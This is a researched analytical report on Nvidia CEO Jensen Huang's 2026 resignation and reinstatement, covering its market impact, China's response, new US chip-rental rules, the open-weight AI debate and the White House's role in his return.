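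The S&P 500 also fell, from 7,592 on 12 November to about 6,955 on 20 November, or 8%. Nvidia's own fall can account for only one or two percentage points of that. If Nvidia had fallen only as much as the index, it would have lost about $340 billion in market value over those six trading days, a third of what it did lose. Trouble at the biggest supplier of AI chips also gave investors a reason to sell shares in other AI companies, which added to the market's fall.

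The leadership crisis probably reduced Nvidia's market value by about $570 billion, a fifth of the total fall. That is how much the company lost in the one week when its shares fell and the market rose. The true figure could be higher, because some of the losses just after 29 October and in the week of the results must also have been related to Huang, and the jump in the shares on his return suggests that investors still cared who was in charge. But even if the crisis had caused all the losses after 6 November, it would explain only 54% of the fall, and that assumes the SEC and the rest of the market had no effect in that period.

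Dan Ives of Wedbush had predicted that Nvidia would lose 25% to 30% of its value if Huang left. It lost 28% between the close on 11 November, just before the resignation, and the close on 20 November. But on Thursday 19 November, before the accounting report, the loss was 16%, and part of that was due to a falling market.

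## How Beijing and Chinese AI companies responded

The Chinese government denied the spy allegation the day after it appeared, and protested strongly when the United States restricted the rental of AI chips on 16 November. It did not mention Huang's resignation in its published briefings and declined to comment on his return. Chinese AI companies relied heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so the new rule hurt them far more than his absence did. Hours before he resigned, Reuters reported that some of them were hurrying to reserve such chips, but it described only enquiries.

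### The ministries' statements

The foreign ministry made the first denial on 30 October. It called The New York Times' story "groundless" and "nothing but a smear against China", according to Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report* (2026).

On 3 November a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a Financial Times report that Nvidia was requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Mao replied that she did not know the details and that cooperation should be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, according to *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 每经网. If the Financial Times was right, Nvidia was already limiting what Chinese customers could rent while Huang still ran the company.

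The ministry repeated its denial on 9 November, the day after Huang admitted an affair. Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026) again includes the words "groundless" and "smear". Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, quotes the ministry calling the claims "purely unsubstantiated" and accusing the United States of using them as a pretext for "technology blockades". The wording probably differs because of translation, not a change of position.

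Two days later, Reuters asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about US lawmakers' calls for tighter chip controls. He said only that China's position on US chip exports "is consistent", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 11, 2026* (2026).

Mao commented again on 12 November, when a BBC journalist asked how China would react if the scandal led to further restrictions. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, she told the United States to "stop fabricating" spy stories as a pretext for limiting technology. She spoke before Nvidia announced the resignation.

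The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of its 13 November briefing, the first after the resignation, contains no question about it. The ministry sometimes leaves exchanges out of its transcripts, so someone may have asked. A Bloomberg journalist asked Mao about a CNN report, which cited several sources, that the intelligence collected on Alice Huang did not prove she was a spy and that the description of her as one was "over-torqued". Mao answered that China had already made its position clear. Asked about a Bloomberg report of banned Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, she said she was not familiar with the situation.

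The new US rule drew the strongest language. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November Guo called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of one country's laws against companies in another) and promised that China would protect its interests. That evening the commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat matters more because the ministry administers China's own export controls, but it specified no measure and set no deadline. Trump was about to attend the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, so Beijing had a good reason to hold back until the leaders had met.

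On 24 November, Bloomberg asked Guo about Huang's reinstatement. "We have no comment on this," he said, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. He also had nothing to add about the US decision to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Beijing may have stayed silent because public approval would have embarrassed Huang a week before he testified to Congress, but governments often decline to comment on who runs a foreign company.

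The denials provide almost no evidence about Alice Huang, because a government would deny running an agent whether or not it had one. The ministry also did not say who she was or whom she worked for. CNN's anonymous sources, who were apparently familiar with the American intelligence, support China's position better than anything the ministry said.

### State media

Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the resignation in one sentence, without comment. Its report, *Jensen Huang resigns as president, CEO, board member of NVIDIA* (2026), is timestamped 10:07 pm Beijing time, 15 minutes after Nvidia filed notice with the US regulator.

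Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, treated the resignation mainly as a business problem for Nvidia and an opening for its competitors. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period* (Chen and Yin, 2026) quotes experts who compared the coming competition among chipmakers to China's Warring States period, when rival kingdoms fought for supremacy. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Chen and Yin that Nvidia would find it hard to quickly replace a leader with such centralised power, and that the next one to three years would matter more than the next few quarters.

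Three days later, the newspaper published replies that publicly listed Chinese companies had given to investors. Global Times' *Several Chinese tech firms report no disruption from Nvidia CEO's exit* (2026) presents the replies as an answer to "hype" in the foreign media. Sharetronic, which sells AI computing services, said that it bought equipment through established channels that did not depend on any individual, and that it was developing options based on Chinese technology. The other two companies named make testing equipment and materials for cooling electronics.

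These replies are weak evidence that the Chinese AI industry was calm. None of the three companies is among China's leading developers of AI models, and a listed company has good reason to reassure its shareholders. The investors had also asked about Huang's departure, but the rule on renting chips, which became public in the United States the same day, was a much greater threat to companies that train models.

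### The report of a rush

Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia computing capacity outside China. They were reacting to the scandal and to what Washington might do about it, not to Huang's resignation, though some later accounts could suggest otherwise. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story, appeared at 3:26 pm Beijing time, almost six and a half hours before Nvidia filed notice that he had resigned.

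AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), another copy of the same report, attributes its details to three unnamed people. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity abroad, and some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it. Two of the three people said smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

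Reuters named none of these companies and reported no quantities, prices or signed contracts. "Rush" is a strong word for what its sources described, since a company that asks about reserving servers may never rent any. Two weeks later, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that Chinese companies had been "scrambling" for capacity, but it cited the same Reuters story. The evidence supports only the claim that several Chinese companies were asking about or considering renting more Nvidia capacity abroad in the days before Huang resigned.

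Two of the sources also said traders and intermediaries inside China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling. Reuters gave no figures for this either. Traders who expect prices to rise will stockpile whether or not any AI company is ready to buy, so the stockpiling is poor evidence of demand from those companies.

Share prices suggest that investors had the same fear. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026) reports heavy selling of shares in the AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax on Friday 13 November, while the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%. Cambricon was up only 1.2% that day, so nearly all of its gain came before the resignation. Investors had apparently been betting since early in the week that Chinese companies would have to buy more Chinese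 chips.

### Why they would hurry

The companies' main worry was the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the US Commerce Department regulate the use of restricted chips over a network. The House of Representatives had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not yet acted. Reuters' sources said the companies feared the scandal would lead the Senate to pass it.

Huang mattered to Chinese AI companies because he was the best-known American opponent of strict chip controls and had direct access to Trump. If he lost his job or his credibility, they would lose an advocate just as Congress became more hostile. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for restricting chip exports to China. The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics warned that tighter controls could arrive by the end of the year.

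The administration restricted remote access within days, without waiting for the Senate. BIS released its rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster places the rule in the context of worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress, which suggests that the scandal affected the timing. But the House vote in January shows that American politicians wanted to restrict remote access long before the public had heard of Alice Huang. This weakens Mao's claim that the spy story was a pretext, since supporters of the restrictions had little need for one.

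Companies that reserved capacity early may have gained little. The rule gives existing arrangements a 90-day grace period, which ends on 17 February 2027. A Chinese company whose rented servers were running by 19 November could expect to keep using them until then, even if the data centre had no licence. A company that had only reserved space in an unfinished data centre probably gained nothing.

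### After Huang's return

Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule threatens that growth even if BIS licenses all the capacity already running.

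Huang's reinstatement on 23 November did not change the rule, so the companies had little reason to relax. No published report shows that they stopped seeking capacity because he was back. By then many were more worried about keeping the capacity they had. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

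Delays to AI models followed. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." These companies have an interest in describing the restrictions as harmful, and a laboratory that is late with a model may welcome something else to blame. But listed companies such as Tencent were also giving their shareholders bad news, which they would normally prefer to avoid.

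Huang may also be less useful to Chinese customers than he was. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects Nvidia to become stricter about compliance to avoid further accusations of being "too cosy with China". Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, concluded that China cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

### What Chinese chips could replace

By 2 December, three of China's largest internet companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, four people told Reuters. The budgets cover rented computing as well as hardware. None had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

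| Company | Reported plan for 2027 | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget | Huawei, and Enflame, which Tencent backs |
| Alibaba | Moving part of a larger overseas Nvidia budget | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Making a similar shift | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source. If it shifted half of that to Chinese suppliers, they would receive more than $2 billion.

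They probably could not make enough chips to earn it. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If it stopped supplying the country, the other suppliers together would have to sell about 2.2 times as much to keep the market the same size. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to the Maybank analyst.

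Chinese designers could once get round this shortage by having chips made abroad, but the same BIS rule restricted that. Foreign factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered the designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Those processes are more than a decade old and far too outdated for a chip meant to compete with Nvidia's. The United States thus made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips and to obtain replacements.

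The chips are also slower. Under Huawei's September 2025 plans, its Ascend 950, due in 2026, would run at one petaflop on 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of an H200. A buyer can make up some of the difference by using more chips, but that takes more electricity and more links between them. Chinese chips can therefore replace Nvidia's more easily in running finished models, where a company can divide users' questions among many small groups of chips, than in training large ones, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Chinese companies rented chips abroad largely for training, and industry executives told Reuters that relying on domestic chips could slow that work.

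Beijing's own policy has added to the shortage. According to a Reuters report of 5 November that Kok and colleagues cite, the government has urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so those chips would provide at least 60% of the capacity that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have abroad at the end of 2026. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding some US licences. The Chinese government was protesting against the loss of rented Nvidia chips while keeping a comparable quantity out of the country, presumably to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

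Some of the money that companies had meant for Nvidia may go unspent. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The Maybank analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from those companies, which are also their competitors in AI models.

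## Whether Huang's fall threatened open-weight AI

Huang was the best-known American supporter of open-weight models, and several commentators wrote after his resignation that his departure would set the models back. He returned within eleven days, too soon for anyone to test most of their predictions. They had good reason to worry about Nvidia's money and about American access to Chinese models, but much less reason to think that open weights were losing support in Washington.

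### Why a chip seller wants free models

A company that uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic pays the developer to answer its questions, and the developer chooses the chips. A company that uses an open-weight model runs it on its own servers or rented ones. It still has to pay for computing, usually on Nvidia's chips because so much AI software is written for CUDA, and it can use the money it saves on the model to buy more computing. Economists call models and computing complements, because when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Huang made the same argument in August 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026).

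Open weights also spread Nvidia's sales over more customers. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains that if a few model developers dominated, they would design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits. A hospital or small software company running a downloaded model will not design its own chips.

In September, Huang said that open models already drove half of Nvidia's business, according to the Chinese report *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (虎嗅网, 2026). Nvidia's results can't confirm this because the company groups customers by type, not by the models they run.

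Closed laboratories are also among Nvidia's largest customers, so Huang avoided presenting open and proprietary models as a choice. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he told developers in March, as quoted in NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. But one senior figure at an AI company told the Financial Times that Huang was "an enemy of the frontier labs" because he wanted models to become a cheap commodity, leaving Nvidia in the best position in the industry. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the newspaper's report.

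### What Nvidia did under Huang

Nvidia publishes its own family of open-weight models called Nemotron. In August it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model that companies can modify and use without paying Nvidia or asking permission. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks the Nemotron team has strong people and the right level of ambition but has not yet succeeded.

Nvidia spent far more on other companies. In September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the website's revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia probably agreed to that price because it wanted to own the site where some 18 million developers find their models, since the site's current earnings can hardly justify it. Huang promised to keep the site open to every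 model, cloud and computing platform, but The Register, a technology news site, urged regulators to block the deal because Nvidia could quietly favour its own hardware there.

Nvidia also committed $6 billion to a non-exclusive licence for technology from Poolside, a start-up that makes open coding models, according to Le Fil IA's *Le départ de Jensen Huang jette un doute* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Together, the two deals cost less than four weeks of Nvidia's profit at its latest quarterly rate. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia was also discussing investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, and a partnership with Reflection AI.

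Huang's lobbying was most visible in July. He told Axios that China's open models were "excellent" and that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Three days later, he used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). He asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools. Anthropic declined to sign the letter, according to *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne.

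Huang was less open with some of Nvidia's software. Nvidia bought the start-up LeptonAI in April 2025 and reportedly promised to publish the code of its core platform, then dropped the plan. The AI engineer Yangqing Jia left Nvidia over the reversal, according to Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*. Huang seems to have supported openness roughly to the extent that it served Nvidia's commercial interests.

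### The argument made in November

Two days after the resignation, Lambert made the fullest case that it threatened open-weight AI. He wrote that companies building on open-weight models are young and still have to find steady revenue. In the long run their advantage should be price, but computing power is so scarce that firms running open models for customers compete little on price. He argued that the companies therefore need several more years, and that Huang was giving them that time with Nvidia's money and his own influence. Lambert expected the funding to "very likely dry up" and feared that nobody else would stop careless regulation early.

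Others made parts of the same argument. A venture capitalist who has invested alongside Nvidia told the Financial Times that the result could be "a much more concentrated world of model providers". Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, told Reuters that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia "could be a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights".

The argument holds only if Huang was the strongest defender of open-weight models in Washington and his successors were unwilling to take over that role. Lowe's warning also depends on the scandal hurting the models' reputation. The obvious link was China, because Huang had publicly defended Chinese models and now faced questions about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

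### Support in Washington without him

Huang was the most vocal defender of open-weight AI, and no other supporter had both so much money and such easy access to the president. On the day he resigned, the analyst Nick Patience called him Nvidia's "main channel to Washington and Beijing" and doubted that any finance chief could easily take over that role.

But the administration already agreed with him about American models. Over the summer it told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was its "clear and long-standing policy". Huang may have helped bring this about, but officials also wanted start-ups to have cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies that support open-weight models can lobby without Nvidia. The investment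 firm Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft and Palantir had all signed the July letter, and The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* counted Meta on the same side.

Huang was much more isolated in defending Chinese models. Axios described his position as a direct challenge to Trump officials and to the American labs that wanted Washington to shut the models out. This mattered to American developers because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Lambert rates Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the best Western open-weight model in some time, but far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Without Huang, American users of Kimi would have lost their most powerful advocate. Developers of American open models would have been less affected because most of their advocates would have remained.

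### Nvidia's policy under Kress

Nvidia announced no change of policy on open models while Colette Kress was interim chief executive. It released a new set of models, Nemotron for Science, on 16 November, four days after the resignation. The release is weak evidence of her intentions, because the work must have been almost finished when Huang left. The committee that Nvidia set up the next day oversees security and exports, and its published remit does not mention open models.

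The Hugging Face purchase was a signed agreement, due to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved, so a new chief executive could not simply have let it lapse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI in response to the resignation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026).

Deals still under discussion were more at risk. Kress had questioned some of Huang's financing of AI infrastructure companies before he left, according to Business Today's *Nvidia interim CEO Colette Kress challenged Jensen Huang's AI financing bets* (2026). Those companies build data centres rather than models, but a finance chief who doubted those investments would probably have scrutinised investments in model developers too. Elon Musk warned that many deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written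 contract". The Financial Times quotes him after a list of start-up deals, but he had been praising Huang's management of the supply chain, so the quote is weaker evidence about start-up deals than its placement suggests. Kress told investors that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Kress promised on the earnings call that Nvidia's ambition "will not change". Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concluded that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans without its founder but had not shown who would choose the next ones. This was a problem for open models because Nvidia's spending on them depended on Huang's judgement about where the industry was going, whereas its chip designs were settled through 2028.

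### The interest that outlasts a chief executive

One objection to these arguments is that Nvidia wants open models because they help it sell chips, which any successor would also want to do. Lambert concedes that the financial interest remains. Patience went further on 18 November in *No Leather Jacket Required* (2026), arguing that Nvidia and the rest of the industry "may well be better off" without Huang. Nvidia's biggest customers would still have been designing their own chips, and a successor would still have needed other buyers.

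The objection is right about the direction of Nvidia's policy but less so about its speed. Nvidia gains little from creating more demand for chips while customers are already struggling to get enough of them. The benefit comes later, when supply catches up or the large customers switch to their own designs. A founder can spend billions on a benefit that distant. Lambert expected Nvidia's first goal after the resignation to be steadying the company, which would give an interim chief executive a reason to delay such spending. He also thinks these are the years that matter for open models.

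Money may also matter less than he feared. In a podcast that Lambert quotes, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis was asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars to beat the Chinese open models. "It's not money, it's talent," he said. Most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are scattered among start-ups. Nvidia's models were still behind even though it had been spending freely under Huang, which supports Patel's view. Probably the fairest forecast came from an unnamed industry figure, who told the Financial Times that open-weight models would not go away, but that losing their greatest financial backer would slow them down.

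### Chinese models and the chip rule

Two proposals against Chinese models surfaced in the week after the resignation. Reuters reported that the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Neither proposal had become a rule by 25 November, and Reuters' account of the debate that day mentions no progress on any bill or rule against publishing open weights.

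In July, three months before the public heard of Alice Huang, Axios described a growing campaign to ban Chinese open models, so the scandal did not start that campaign. Garbarino and Moolenaar also wanted the government to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power, arguing that the country needed these models to compete with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 16 November on renting chips did more damage than any other measure, although it does not mention open weights as its target. American developers download models from Moonshot AI and Z.AI, both of which now face delays, so a rule meant to slow Chinese laboratories could also leave Americans with fewer good open models. Lambert, writing two days before the rule came out, mainly feared state and national laws on the models themselves. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing, and to that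 extent it harmed open-weight AI.

### The case for restricting open weights

Some people would not have minded if Huang's departure had weakened open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to parts of Huang's July statement because a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon from publicly available material. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for such requests, refuse them and cut off the user. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, which is a reason to check this argument, just as Nvidia's profits are a reason to check Huang's.

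Delangue replies that open models make the world safer, because defenders far outnumber attackers and need the same tools. This is more convincing for computer security than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often fix it within days, but nobody can make people immune to a new disease that quickly. Even in computer security, Lambert expects a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model and calls it "a matter of when, not if". He still opposes hasty restrictions, because an industry of independent developers would be hard to rebuild after a collapse. Publishing a dangerous model is also hard to undo, so the dispute is largely about how close open models are to being that dangerous.

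### After the reinstatement

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened in the board's decision to reinstate Huang partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that motive. If the account is right, Huang mattered a great deal to open-weight AI, as the commentators had written. It would also mean that Trump and Vance supported American open-weight models even without Huang in office to persuade them.

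His return removed the immediate threat to Nvidia's funding, but he became more cautious in advocating for open models. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he called them "important to America's freedom to innovate" and said they could help researchers improve the safety and security of AI. He did not repeat his July defence of Chinese models. "Whatever the policy outcome", he added, the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. A short statement to senators investigating his links with a suspected Chinese agent was a poor place to praise Kimi, and he may do so again later. For the time being, though, American users of Chinese models lacked the public support they most needed from him.

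## How Huang regained his post on 23 November

Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang on Monday 23 November, six days after telling investors they did not intend to. In those six days the share price fell sharply and the public learned of an accounting inquiry. President Trump and his officials also assured the directors that the government had no evidence that Huang had committed a crime. His supporters had been working for his return since the day he resigned.

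### The campaign and the petition

Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation on 12 November, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc (2026) cites in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. The allies included Uber founder Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood.

Other supporters set up an online petition called "Stand with Jensen". It had more than 115,000 signatures by the afternoon of Saturday 14 November, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026), which notes that nobody had independently verified the count or the signatories' identities. The site's counter stood at 133,326 on Sunday, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), and Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026)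 gives more than 179,000 on Monday morning. Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, both signed.

Current and former Nvidia employees and investors also signed, but most of the names must have belonged to other people. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, who would have made up only a fifth of the signatories even if all of them had signed. Some employees did not want Huang back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*. So although the petition is good evidence that Huang was popular, it is a poor guide to what his staff as a whole wanted.

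The petitioners asked the board to reinstate Huang during an independent investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* quotes the complaint in its title. The complaint had some merit, since the directors had accepted his resignation before their investigator could have done much work. But companies often suspend an executive during an inquiry without prejudging the outcome, because employees find it hard to speak freely about someone who controls their pay.

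### Huang's offer and the board's refusal

On Tuesday 17 November, Huang offered on X to return. He admitted "serious mistakes" in his personal life and regretted the problems he had caused the board. He wrote that he would be "honored" to come back if the directors decided that his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company and America (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). Because he made the offer publicly rather than privately, hours before an earnings call, the directors could hardly avoid answering it in front of investors.

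They answered that evening, when it was already 18 November in Asia. Harvey Jones, the chair, opened the call by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He ruled out questions about the resignation, and none of the eight analysts who asked questions named Huang. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) reports that Jones said the board wanted a permanent chief executive quickly but would not rush the choice.

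Nvidia's shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading. The record results published that day probably explain most of the rise, but investors evidently did not see the refusal as a disaster. Two days earlier, Dan Ives, the Wedbush analyst who had predicted that the shares would fall steeply if Huang left, had told Newsweek that he saw "no chance" of a comeback.

### Trump's change of mind

Trump did not call for Huang's return at first. On the day of the resignation, he wrote on Truth Social that only Tim Cook of Apple could take Huang's place. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia and a chief executive from outside the company. On Monday 16 November, Trump told reporters that he "would not mind" if the board reinstated Huang, and that Huang had "learned a big lesson".

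By Friday 20 November, Trump wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", according to *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Trump added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had described Huang to him as a brilliant man. US officials suspected China's intelligence service of targeting Huang. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, calling it "the best thing for the company" and for the country.

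Accounts differ on when Trump began working to reinstate Huang. Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, write that he started almost immediately after the resignation. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), dates his decision to late the following week. The later date fits Trump's public remarks better, because he is unlikely to have proposed Cook for the job while already trying to restore Huang.

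The best-supported explanation for Trump's change of mind is that he feared for the economy. Officials told CBS News that this was why he pushed for Huang's reinstatement (*Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). A source told Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt that "Jensen is too big to fail" (*Too big to fail*, 2026). The biggest technology companies had spent roughly $800 billion on data centres during the year, and some economists worried that growth would slow if share prices kept falling. Trump told CNBC that the falling market had "probably" influenced him, but that Huang's ideas for future chips mattered more.

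Huang's allies also appealed to Trump's distrust of the intelligence agencies. A Trump adviser told Curi and colleagues that the allies had tried to convince Trump that "deep staters" were working against Huang. If Trump believed this, he had a reason to discount the agencies' warnings.

His fear that a Chinese company might hire Huang is less convincing, because Huang owned about 3.5% of Nvidia and US rules already restricted the help that Americans could give to makers of advanced chips in China. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that Huang was no security risk, since an executive who might leave to design chips for China would be one.

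Trump also had a financial interest. His Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier, according to Madhani and Rugaber. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio with computer models that copy share indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. This is a good answer to any suggestion of insider trading, but he still stood to gain when the shares rose. He could have gained up to $15 million from Huang's return, according to a headline in Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang had also been a major donor to Trump's White House ballroom.

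### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

After returning from China, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. One of Huang's allies set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance. Vance had worked in Silicon Valley before entering politics, and the White House thought he had the standing to win over hesitant directors, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press. Colette Kress, who was still running the company, took no part in the talks.

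The New York Times reported that Vance tried to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Trump said the directors had asked for the security assurance. He told the newspaper that he first checked with Attorney General Todd Blanche and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, because he could not recommend Huang and then "all of a sudden have somebody get indicted".

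For the next 48 hours, Trump, Vance and other officials passed Blanche's assurances on to directors, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026). The Journal called their lobbying "unprecedented". Madhani and Rugaber write that Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also helped persuade the board. This was a quick reversal for Bessent. Curi and colleagues report only that he softened his position on the Sunday.

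Published accounts of Trump's own part vary in how directly they say he dealt with the board:

| Account | Trump's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's board | Not mentioned; the board received "input from senior levels" of the government | Press release |
| Trump | Spoke to the board "directly and indirectly" and "convinced them" | Interview with CNBC |
| White House | "Totally involved" | Its communications director, to Newsweek |
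| Semafor, a news site | Dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang | One person familiar with the matter |
| CBS News | Pushed for the reinstatement over economic concerns, while officials gave the company assurances | Administration officials |

Trump clearly intervened, but it is less clear that he addressed a board meeting. Curi and colleagues write that he told CNBC he had called into one on Sunday night. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump declined to say whether he had called in, answering, "Basically, I was represented at the board." Semafor's single source is therefore the best evidence for the call in that day's coverage. Three House committees were due to interview Huang on 1 December and could ask him about it.

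Nvidia's wording is accurate but leaves out the most important fact, which is that the president was vouching for Huang's safety while also campaigning to get him the job. An investor reading about "input" would probably imagine security officials answering the directors' questions.

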